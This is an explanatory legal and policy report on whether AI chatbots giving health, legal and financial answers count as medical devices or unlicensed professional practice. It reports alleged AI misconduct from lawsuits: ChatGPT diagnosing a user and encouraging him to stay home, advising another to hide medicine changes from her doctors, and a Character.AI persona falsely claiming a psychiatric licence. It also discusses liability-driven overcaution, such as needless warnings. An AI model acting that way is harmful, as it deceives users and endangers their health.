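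Language models have another problem with criterion 4. The FDA recommends telling the professional how the developer built and tested the software, what data it used and how its logic applied to the patient. A model can cite a guideline for its answer, but the citation doesn't show how the model arrived at that answer. McDermott Will & Schulte advises developers to consider whether professionals can get enough information about the training data to review a recommendation. Danzis and Dworkin found that neither document directly addresses medical chatbots for clinicians or consumers.

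### Device-like answers from general models

General models can write the kind of answer that would make dedicated software a medical device. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two popular models could be induced to give such answers, and both readily did across a range of scenarios. Their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, reported that this happened despite instructions to stay within the FDA's guidance. Device-like answers were most frequent in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

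The study predates the January 2026 guidance, so some single recommendations that it counted as device-like might now qualify for enforcement discretion. The emergency results are less likely to change, because software for urgent decisions still fails criterion 4. Suppressing device-like answers would be a poor remedy, because someone who describes a heart attack needs to be told "call an ambulance now". Yet software that gives such specific, urgent instructions is among the hardest to fit into the exemption.

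The study examines what models write, but the legal test is what their makers intend, so it is unclear whether a generated sentence is itself evidence of intended use. The regulation mentions written statements, but only by the people responsible for the labelling or their representatives. Nobody at OpenAI chooses the words "You have orthostatic hypotension" when a model generates them, so it is hard to call them the company's statement in the ordinary sense.

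There is a better argument for treating the sentence as evidence of design. Developers choose the training examples, write the system prompt and test the model before release. Nobody at WHOOP wrote each user's reading either, but the FDA still used the way the product displayed readings as evidence. The wellness guidance covers a product's outputs, interface and functions as well as its advertising.

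The comparison with WHOOP is limited because WHOOP built its feature to produce one kind of estimate, while a chatbot also writes recipes and cover letters. A determined user can sometimes obtain a diagnosis that the developer trained the model to avoid. OpenAI could cite its published rule against definitive medical advice as evidence that it didn't design its models to give such advice. If a single diagnostic sentence were enough to make a model a device, every general model would be one. But the FDA assesses a product's functions separately, so it could treat a health feature as a device without regulating the chatbot's other functions.

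How much this evidence counts should depend on how often the model writes such sentences and what the developer knows about it. One diagnosis that a user gets after ten attempts to get round the rules is weak evidence of intent. If a model names a condition as fact in most conversations about symptoms, and its developer saw this in testing and released it anyway, that is good evidence of what the product is for. Neither of the January documents settles this question.

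An article on Mondaq suggested that wellness companies might also claim a First Amendment right to market such products without regulation, as long as their claims are true. After the closeout letter, WHOOP had little reason to test that argument.

### ChatGPT Health and "not intended for diagnosis"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, saying it would use people's uploaded health records to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies. The company also said the product is meant to support medical care and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In July it rolled out Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for medical records. CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week.

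Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that OpenAI's statement does not keep the product outside device law. They note that the FDA can consider actual use, design and the circumstances of distribution. They also argue that people will predictably use the product to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor, and that a company that doesn't prevent this has made diagnosis part of the design.

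The argument from known use fits the regulation well, since OpenAI almost certainly knows that people ask its models about symptoms. The argument from missing safeguards is weaker, because a company can fail to prevent a use without intending it, and OpenAI trains its models to avoid unqualified diagnoses and to refer people to professionals. Martin and Peile also think that the FDA should be obliged to act, but the agency has just expanded its use of enforcement discretion, so it could agree that the product is a device and still choose not to enforce the requirements.

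The functions that OpenAI advertises may be better evidence of intended use than the missing safeguards. Explaining what potassium does is general information, but "Your potassium is low, probably because of your water tablets" is a diagnostic claim about one person, based on that person's records. Both replies could help someone "understand test results", so the advertised purpose covers statements that the disclaimer appears to rule out. If the second kind of reply is typical, the disclaimer describes the product poorly.

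A disclaimer such as "not intended to diagnose" is therefore evidence of intended use, but it is not conclusive. One of the FDA's wellness examples is a wearable for elite athletes with a label that limits it to exercise and a disclaimer against diagnostic use. The disclaimer helps there because the marketing and outputs are consistent with it. In the WHOOP letter, the FDA gave the disclaimers little weight because it thought the rest of the product contradicted them.

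### What the FDA has done about generative AI

The FDA has cleared at least one product in which patients talk to a language model. The clearance letter is dated 23 December 2025, and the product's maker, UpDoc, announced it on 25 June 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, UpDoc describes the product as the first software device with a patient-facing language model.

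The clearance covers software for managing type 2 diabetes medication. A health care provider specifies the treatment plan, and the patient reports data to the UpDoc agent by voice or chat and receives new instructions under that plan. This is much narrower than answering "What's wrong with me?", because a professional has already made the diagnosis. McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to continue to support clinicians rather than make independent decisions, partly because of state laws on practising medicine.

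MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. This seems to conflict with the UpDoc clearance, unless the product was not yet on sale or the writer used a narrower definition.

The FDA has mostly asked for advice about chatbots without clearance. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes a November 2025 meeting where the agency's advisory committee discussed hypothetical therapy chatbots for people with major depression. Members were uneasy about a version available without a prescription, and several wanted a clinician to monitor its use. One member thought this version sounded more like a wellness app and said the FDA would have to define therapy before regulating it. Another noted that even experienced clinicians find depression hard to diagnose.

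In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) proposes to judge the risk of a device that uses generative AI by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A tool that explains a term would rank low on both, while one that changes a prescription by itself would rank high. The law firm Covington (2026) reads the paper as a sign that the FDA does not plan a separate standard of evidence for these devices.

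The paper leaves the status of general chatbots open. Katten reports that the FDA defines a generative AI device as something that already meets the statutory definition of a device and relies on generative AI. Whether ChatGPT is a device therefore has to be decided before this definition can apply. Katten also notes that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures of risk but asks the FDA to keep tools that are not devices out of the framework. The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. As of early December 2026, the FDA had taken no public enforcement action against a general-purpose chatbot.

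### Intended purpose in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines "intended purpose" as the use that the manufacturer indicates on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the clinical evaluation. The manufacturer supplies all of these, whereas the American regulation also mentions design, distribution and known use. A consistent statement that a product is not for diagnosis should therefore carry more weight in the EU, though it would carry less if the company's adverts showed people diagnosing themselves.

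The class of software with a medical purpose depends on how people use its information. Under Rule 11 of the regulation as the EU adopted it in 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A symptom checker that might tell someone with a heart attack to stay at home could easily fall into a high class.

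Approval would also be difficult. *A future role for health applications of large language models* lists variable output, poor explainability and hallucination (plausible but false statements) as obstacles for medical products based on these models. According to the *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the EU and UK systems require developers to demonstrate safety and to assess and validate updates before making them. These requirements would be hard to meet for a general assistant whose model changes every few months.

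The UK also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. In 2023 its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but probably is one if the developer adapts or directs it to a medical purpose. So a general chatbot that sometimes names a condition could stay outside device law, while a product promoted for interpreting symptoms would probably fall within it, even if both used the same model. British rules are based on older EU directives that had no equivalent of Rule 11, so medical software in the UK has often fallen into the lowest class, in which manufacturers can certify most products themselves.

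## Licensing and adviser rules in medicine, law and finance

Licensing law regulates who may do certain kinds of work, unlike device law, which regulates products. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers do much of their work by telling people things, so the rules have to distinguish regulated advice from the same knowledge in a book or newspaper. In all three fields, that distinction depends heavily on whether the speaker applies the knowledge to one person's circumstances. The fields differ more in how they treat disclaimers.

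### What counts as practising medicine

Each American state defines the practice of medicine for itself. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it an offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition without a licence. New York's definition also covers diagnosing, treating and prescribing.

"Orthostatic hypotension is a drop in blood pressure on standing" defines a condition without diagnosing anyone or prescribing anything. "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a diagnosis, and "Take one tablet every morning" is close to a prescription. Hedging may not stop a statement from being a diagnosis, because doctors often diagnose in terms of probability. "This is probably pneumonia" can be a diagnosis, and so can reassurance such as "this is nothing serious".

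States wrote these laws for human practitioners, and how they apply to software is unsettled. A model cannot hold a licence, so plaintiffs argue that its developer practises medicine through it. The developer can reply that it supplies a general tool and that none of its staff assessed anyone. Courts would have to decide to whom a generated diagnosis should be attributed. The same problem arises in device law when determining a product's intended use.

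An injured person can rely on a licensing law in a lawsuit even if no prosecutor enforces it. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The defendant then has to show that it took reasonable care. Without this presumption, the plaintiff would have to prove what a careful AI company would have done, and there are few established standards for that.

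### Laws against implying a licence

California has long reserved titles such as "M.D." for licence holders. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends these restrictions to companies that develop or deploy AI. It prohibits any term, letter or phrase that implies a licensed human is providing the care, advice, reports or assessments. Because the law covers a system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, it applies to what a model writes in conversation. The invented examples below show how it differs from the older law on practising medicine.

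| Wording | Implies a licensed human (AB 489)? | Diagnoses or treats (section 2052)? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your doctor may suggest a blood test." | No | No |
| "As your doctor, I suggest plenty of rest." | Yes | Probably |
| "You have orthostatic hypotension." | Unclear, since it uses no title | Yes |
| "I am an AI, not a doctor. You have orthostatic hypotension." | Probably not | Yes |

The last row shows the limit of a disclaimer. It corrects a false impression about the speaker, but the diagnosis is still there.

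Illinois went further for mental health with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. The act bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

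The Illinois definition of therapy includes services to "improve" someone's mental health, which could cover a lot of everyday emotional support. But the law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. "Slow breathing helps many people during a panic attack" therefore looks safe, while "Let's start your treatment for panic disorder" does not. Adding "I'm not a therapist" to the second sentence probably wouldn't help, because the law restricts providing therapy as well as using the title.

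In 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, alleging that a character presented as a psychiatrist told an investigator it was licensed in the state and gave an invalid licence number. The state asked a court to stop the company's characters from practising medicine unlawfully. Character.AI has pointed to the disclaimers in its chats, which describe the characters as fictional. These may persuade someone who came for a story, but someone looking for a psychiatrist has to guess whether to believe the disclaimer or the character. A developer can avoid this problem fairly easily by training its model never to claim a licence when someone sincerely asks for help.

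### Scott Winters's suit against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters argues that ChatGPT went from providing information to practising medicine without a licence. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes many of GPT-4o's messages to him, so readers can see where that change might have happened.

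| Date | What ChatGPT allegedly wrote | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Several possible reasons for a numb thigh, when to seek care, and a suggestion to consult a provider | General information with referrals |
| February 2025 | That certain results on a prostate blood test were "not typically expected" with his type of prostatitis | General information, but close to a reading of his own result |
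| March 2025 | A schedule of morning, midday and evening doses for two supplements | Personal advice |
| June 2025 | That his dizziness was dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure | Diagnostic claim |
| July 2025 | That tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous" | Diagnostic claim |

The first answer is close to what OpenAI's guidance recommends. The second was also mostly about the condition, but ChatGPT asked whether the results were his and offered "specific strategies to target your situation". By June he was entering his sitting and standing blood pressure, and ChatGPT was ruling out some conditions and calling others more probable.

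Winters spent much of the following weeks in a recliner. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged this and suggested that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten "episodes". That resembles a conditional referral, but if his account is right, the threshold was dangerously wrong. On 13 July he was taken to hospital with large blood clots in both lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors attributed the clots to immobility and thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. One doctor wrote that they did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

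ChatGPT called the tenderness in his groin "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his existing problems. The hedge allowed for another explanation, but ChatGPT apparently didn't tell him how to recognise one. A list of signs of a blood clot would have been more useful to him than any change in how confident the answer sounded.

Tech Justice Law also alleges that "disclaimers" became rarer as Winters relied on ChatGPT more. Its example from 2024 is a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider, which is a referral. ChatGPT still made some referrals, but weaker ones. It wrote that medicines could help "with a skilled provider", but added that Winters was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". A reader could easily conclude that the clinic had little to add.

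These are allegations, and Winters's lawyers chose which messages to quote from more than a year of conversations. Some facts in the complaint also complicate the question of cause. Paramedics examined Winters after he became dizzy during a sermon on 8 June and told him he appeared stable. People at his church thought he should go to hospital. His wife, a registered nurse, later wanted him to attend the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended, while ChatGPT allegedly supported a plan to recover at home.

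OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never be a substitute for medical care. In Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), he also argued that treating chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. The second point is reasonable with regard to cause, but neither point answers the claim about practising medicine, because lacking a licence is part of the offence.

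### How strong the licensing claims are

The claim under section 2052 fits the quoted messages well because they name a condition, set out a treatment plan and recommend doses. ChatGPT allegedly also approved a combination of two prescription antidepressants. Whether OpenAI "practised" medicine is a harder question.

The claim under AB 489 is weaker, partly because the events took place in 2025, before the law came into force. Tech Justice Law's examples for this claim are also confident assessments and the use of earlier chats as a kind of medical history, rather than the use of a professional title. A court could decide that a confident tone implies a licence, but then nearly any clear medical answer might break the law.

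Winters also alleges that ChatGPT practised psychotherapy without a licence by using open-ended prompts and "clinical empathy" to change his feelings and behaviour. If that were enough, much of what pastors and friends do would also count as unlicensed psychotherapy.

California lets unlicensed people offer some alternative treatments if they tell clients in writing that they have no licence and get a written acknowledgement. They may not advise someone to stop a prescribed drug, or diagnose and treat in a way that risks serious harm. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI can't use this exception, partly because it did not disclose that GPT-4o was unlicensed. A standard disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window would probably not be enough, since the client hasn't acknowledged it and the limits on dangerous treatment would still apply.

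The court may never need to settle these points. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* lists eight claims in the suit, including defective design and failure to warn, and Winters could win or lose on those alone. According to Reuters, he also wants the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. This would protect people only if the last message told them to call an ambulance.

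### Other suits over medicines and diagnoses

Several other families and users have sued OpenAI over advice about drugs. In Turner-Scott v. OpenAI, filed in May 2026, the family of a man who died of an overdose alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed, tailored dosing recommendations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family considers them unlicensed practice and also relies on the state's ban on implying a licence. Because the man died in 2025, the implied-licence claim may face the same date problem as Winters's.

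David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, says he was hospitalised with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* in October 2026. The reassurance may matter most, because choosing a medicine with a chatbot is less dangerous if a doctor still reviews the choice.

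The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, sued OpenAI on 27 October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT effectively practised medicine by designing a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine. Her daily dose of the drug, lamotrigine, went from 400 milligrams to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), which notes that no court has tested the allegation that this contributed to her death. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that ChatGPT allegedly advised her to hide the changes from her doctors.

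Wan's case shows how the same knowledge can protect or endanger someone. "Stopping lamotrigine suddenly can cause seizures, so doctors usually reduce it gradually" is general information, and useful to anyone tempted to stop. A list of doses for the coming weeks is personal advice, and it assumes that this patient should stop, which only someone who knew her history could judge. If the allegation about secrecy is true, the secrecy was worse than a missing referral, because it would have removed the people most likely to notice the danger.

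An assistant can also diagnose someone who isn't in the conversation. In Doe v. OpenAI, filed in April 2026, a woman accuses the company of reinforcing a stalker's delusions. Watwe (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* that she wants the court to prohibit "diagnostic-style" psychological analyses of identifiable people. The evidence for a sentence such as "Your ex-partner has narcissistic personality disorder" is usually one angry person's account, which is even weaker than the evidence for most diagnoses from a chat, and the ex-partner isn't there to correct it.

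### Legal information and legal advice

Lawyers usually distinguish legal information, which explains rules and procedures, from legal advice, which applies them to someone's facts or goals. For example, court staff can tell a tenant which form to use to reply and when the reply is due, but not which defence to choose.

Many states also treat drafting as legal practice. In Texas, the definition includes preparing court documents, giving advice, and providing other services that require legal skill. An assistant can therefore meet the definition by producing a finished motion for the user's case, even if it never writes "you should".

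Licensing rules mostly don't restrict books. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, adopting the view that Dacey had no personal relationship with any reader. Software is harder to classify because it can respond to the person using it.

A 1999 Texas case concerned Quicken Family Lawyer, a Parsons Technology program that offered more than 100 forms, such as wills and leases. It asked users questions and adapted the document to their answers. The state's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee sued Parsons. The company had warned users in a disclaimer that the program could not determine which form was right for them and that they should rely on their own judgement or a lawyer's.

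The federal judge nevertheless ruled against Parsons and banned the program's sale in Texas. The judge thought the program did more than show people how to fill in a blank form, and that its presentation made the documents seem reliable in a way that could mislead users. Parsons stated in its disclaimer that it did not tailor anything to the individual, but the program adapted documents to each user's answers. A product that diagnoses has much the same problem when its label says "not intended for diagnosis".

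The Texas legislature disagreed with the result and changed the law within months. Making or selling books, forms or software no longer counts as practicing law in Texas if the products "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. The disclaimer that had failed to protect Parsons could have been enough to make the same program lawful under the new rule. An appeals court then cancelled the judgment against the company.

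A chatbot's developer can reasonably argue that this exemption covers its product, because the text mentions computer software and the program that prompted the change already adapted its output to users. But a Texas court might think that a model which discusses a lawsuit for weeks and drafts each filing is providing a service, and that the legislature meant to exempt only products. The developer would also need to put the statement where users see it, since a sentence deep in the terms of service is hardly conspicuous.

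North Carolina's 2016 exemption for interactive legal websites requires a local lawyer to have reviewed the blank templates. The provider must also tell customers that the forms do not replace a lawyer's advice, and it may not disclaim its liability. These conditions protect customers more than a notice alone would, but they don't suit a language model, which writes new text for each user instead of filling in a reviewed template.

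### DoNotPay and Nippon Life

The company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

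The FTC's case rested on deceptive advertising, so the agency did not have to decide whether DoNotPay practised law. For the same reason, the order offers little guidance on how an assistant should word an individual answer. It does show that a developer can face regulatory action for describing accurate legal information as equivalent to a lawyer's work.

In 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over answers ChatGPT gave to Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed disability benefits from Nippon and settled the dispute. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then supported her wish to challenge the settlement by producing "legally questionable arguments" and drafting a motion. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the complaint attributes a new lawsuit, 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements to her use of ChatGPT. National Law Review lists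 the claims, filed in a federal court in Illinois, as interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law.

The unlicensed-practice claim is strongest on the drafting of the motion, because drafting for a particular case is lawyers' work. Nippon will find it harder to show that OpenAI should pay for it. Dela Torre had a right to represent herself, and she decided what to file. Someone with a library and a word processor could have sent the court the same documents, though probably not as many.

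A better answer might have begun, "Courts usually reopen a settlement only for reasons such as fraud or duress. Did anything like that happen?" The first sentence is legal information that thirty polished filings could obscure. The question moves towards advice, since a useful reply depends on her facts. A strict rule against legal advice would also stop an assistant from telling her that her case is weak, which may be the most valuable thing a lawyer could tell someone in her position.

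### When financial information becomes advice

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about securities such as shares and bonds. Advisers normally have to register. Congress excluded publishers of genuine financial publications of "general and regular circulation", so a newspaper can recommend Acme stock to its readers without registering.

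The Supreme Court explained the exclusion in Lowe v. SEC (1985). Christopher Lowe lost his registration as an adviser after criminal convictions but kept publishing investment newsletters. The court allowed this because the newsletters were impersonal. They contained Lowe's own commentary, came out regularly rather than in response to market events, and did not address any subscriber's portfolio or needs.

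A chatbot's answers have some of these features. If every user who asks about Acme gets roughly the same analysis, the answer is impersonal in much the same way as a newsletter. But an assistant replies to one person at a time, whenever that person asks, so "regular circulation" describes this poorly. If it writes "Given your mortgage and your age, sell half your Acme shares", the developer can hardly rely on Lowe. Whether the developer is an investment adviser would still depend on the rest of the definition, including whether it is in the business of giving such advice and receives compensation.

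The EU defines investment advice more precisely, as a personal recommendation about a particular financial instrument, such as a named fund or share. A recommendation counts only if the adviser presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on their circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not count.

| Possible answer to "What should I do with my savings?" | Recommends a particular instrument? | Presented as suitable, or based on circumstances? | Personal recommendation? |
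|---|---|---|---|
| "An index fund follows a market index, minus costs." | No | No | No |
| "With 30 years until you retire, you could hold mostly shares." | No | Yes | No |
| "Fund A charges less than Fund B." | No, it only compares them | No | Probably not |
| "You have no debts and 30 years until you retire, so Fund A would suit you." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second answer is personal advice in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside the EU definition as long as it names no instrument. "Hold on to your Fund A units" can be a personal recommendation even though the person does nothing, since the definition covers holding as well as buying and selling. OpenAI's approved answer about Acme stock, which recommends broad index funds for most people, is fairly safe under this definition because it picks no fund and uses none of the user's circumstances.

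In 2010 the Committee of European Securities Regulators advised that if a firm tells a client a product would suit their needs, a disclaimer saying this is not advice is unlikely to stop it from being advice. Hedging has a similarly limited effect. "Fund A might be a good fit for someone with your income" is less forceful than "buy Fund A", but it still presents the fund as suitable.

### Targeted support in the UK

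Since April 2026, UK firms with permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have been able to offer "targeted support", which is meant to fall between general information and individual advice. A firm defines a group of customers with similar circumstances and prepares a suggestion that suits the group. For example, the firm might suggest that customers with large cash savings and no expensive debts consider investing some of the money, and name a product.

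The firm doesn't have to examine each customer's finances in full, but it must make clear that the suggestion is for people like them and is not individual advice. This wording is accurate because the suggestion, like a screening result, is based on a group. If the firm defines the group badly, the suggestion will be wrong for many customers.

Targeted support is a regulated activity, so an AI company needs the FCA's permission to provide it and isn't covered just because it uses the phrase "people like you". UK law is also stricter for unauthorised firms. An authorised firm generally gives regulated investment advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, but an unauthorised firm may need permission to give any advice on the merits of a particular investment. "Acme is a good buy at this price" might therefore create legal problems for a chatbot's developer in the UK, even if the answer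 uses no information about the reader.

### What a disclaimer achieves in each field

| Field | Where a disclaimer helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | It can correct the impression that a licensed human is speaking | A diagnosis or treatment plan can still count as practice |
| Law | In Texas, a conspicuous notice can take software outside the practice of law | Most of the protection comes from that statute, and the notice in Parsons failed without it |
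| Finance | It can make clear that general commentary is not meant for one investor | A recommendation presented as suitable for the reader remains advice |

Texas is unusual in letting a disclaimer change how the law classifies software. Its exemption makes most sense if people read the disclaimer and adjust how much they rely on the product, but there is little experimental evidence that they do. The exemption can also be justified because many people who buy a will-writing program would otherwise have no will, so the program may help them even if they ignore the disclaimer.

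That argument is weaker for medicines, because someone can often replace a badly drafted lease but can't undo the effects of coming off an anti-seizure drug. A legislature that copied the Texas exemption into medical law would be relying on a short notice to prevent much more serious harm.

### The free-speech objection

All these rules restrict what people may tell each other, and in the United States the First Amendment limits such restrictions. Anyone may publish a book about depression or debt, and critics of licensing argue that the government should not be able to stop the same person from answering a friend's or stranger's question when the help consists only of words. Their objection is strongest when people would otherwise get no advice.

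Upsolve, a nonprofit that helps people with debt, challenged New York's rules on legal practice in court. It wanted to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to help people sued by debt collectors fill in a simple answer form provided by the state. Many defendants in these cases never respond and lose automatically. In 2022 a federal judge stopped New York from enforcing the rules against the programme.

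An appeals court set that order aside in September 2025, in Upsolve v. James. It accepted that the rules restricted Upsolve's speech but found them content-neutral. The trial judge had applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The appeals court held that the rules had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that a rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. It sent the case back for a decision under that test, so it did not decide whether New York can stop the programme.

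The Supreme Court gave the objection more support in March 2026, in Chiles v. Salazar. A licensed counsellor had challenged a Colorado law that banned therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Lower courts had treated her counselling as professional conduct, which states can regulate fairly freely. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the law, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts had to examine it much more strictly.

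After Chiles, a state can't defend a rule about advice just by calling the advice "treatment". But unlike Colorado's law, ordinary licensing laws don't favor one viewpoint. A rule against unlicensed diagnosis applies to both "you have depression" and "you don't have depression". Laws such as AB 489 are even easier to defend, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims, such as a chatbot's false claim to be a licensed psychiatrist.

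The main reply to the objection is that licensing concerns a relationship as well as words. In a separate opinion in Lowe, Justice White argued that someone who takes a client's affairs in hand and exercises judgement for them in light of their individual needs is practising a profession, and that the state can require a licence for this. The client relies on that judgement because they can't easily check it. This reasoning explains why a doctor needs a licence but the author of a medical book doesn't. It also fits the later conversations in Winters's complaint better than the early ones, since by June 2025 he was allegedly reporting symptoms and following a plan ChatGPT wrote for him.

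The reply doesn't justify every restriction. Upsolve's volunteers were to follow a training guide and help with one form, so the risk of bad advice was small, and the need was great. A developer could similarly limit an assistant to a narrow task and content that lawyers have reviewed. A general chatbot that will draft any motion is harder to defend on those grounds.

It is also unclear whether a model's output counts as anyone's speech. In May 2025, in a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech. Developers can argue that their training choices express the company's views, or that users have a right to receive information regardless of what produces it. But if a company claims its model's answers as its own speech and a licensing board objects to a diagnosis, the company will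 find it harder to say that nobody there made one.

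## Choosing between a cautious answer and a plain one

The law rules out some wordings but leaves developers a wide choice. When someone asks about a headache, an assistant can keep to general remarks and suggest seeing a doctor, or it can say which cause is most likely, what to do now and which signs would change that advice. There are serious arguments for both approaches, though each relies on premises that are only partly true.

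### The argument for caution

It seems safest for an assistant to say little about the individual and refer them to a professional, because it cannot examine the person, readers tend to trust it too much, and mistakes about health, law or money can do serious harm. *RubRIX* (2026) applies this view to AI systems that help caregivers. It provides a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an answer. Graders check for claims such as "You/they have X condition", and for failures to hedge, to defer to professionals or to acknowledge the chatbot's limits.

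An assistant can't listen to someone's chest, but an examination often doesn't settle the diagnosis either. Most primary care consultations end without a definitive diagnosis, as Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*. At least 37% of emergency patients go home without a diagnosis of the underlying disease, according to *Simulation-based mastery learning compared to standard education for discussing diagnostic uncertainty*. For example, someone who arrives with chest pain may leave with only "chest pain" as the diagnosis. By then, though, the doctor has normally excluded the dangerous causes, which an assistant can't do. The lack of an examination is therefore a good reason to withhold a firm diagnosis or firm reassurance, but not to withhold likely causes and warning signs.

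There is better evidence that readers trust AI answers too much, since lay people have rated inaccurate ones about as highly as doctors' replies. But such readers may also trust an assistant's warnings too much. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. Some patients could use a chatbot before their appointment. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used it, so the effect on users was probably several times larger.

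Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's pattern to developers' fear of liability. People may blame a company for a harmful drug, but the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. However, the experiment didn't test this motive, and a chatbot might also warn about antibiotics because doctors overprescribe them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the patients were better off, but it does show that a warning about one option can push people towards another.

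The most persuasive part of the argument for caution is the harm that mistakes could do. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 400 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South, of which 128 were scored as high-risk. In 56 of those 128, or 14% of all the conversations, ChatGPT went beyond its scope without a referral, played down a problem or failed to point to urgent care in a probable emergency. The scores are judgements about risk, so they don't show how many people came to harm.

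Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that needless warnings endanger people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who may respond with repeated checking, excessive cleaning or unnecessary tests. They argue on utilitarian grounds that caution which suits most users doesn't maximise well-being if it neglects the most vulnerable. Following Kant, they also argue that a company which adds warnings to protect itself treats those users merely as a means. The Kantian argument is weaker when the warning also helps the reader, since a referral that a company added for fear of a lawsuit can still save a life.

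The evidence in the same paper is slight. Guo and colleagues asked three models 21 questions based on the concerns of two team members who have or had OCD, and did not check whether any answer was too relaxed. They also note that direct reassurance may hinder recovery from anxiety, so telling worried people that they are fine isn't the solution.

### The argument for plain answers

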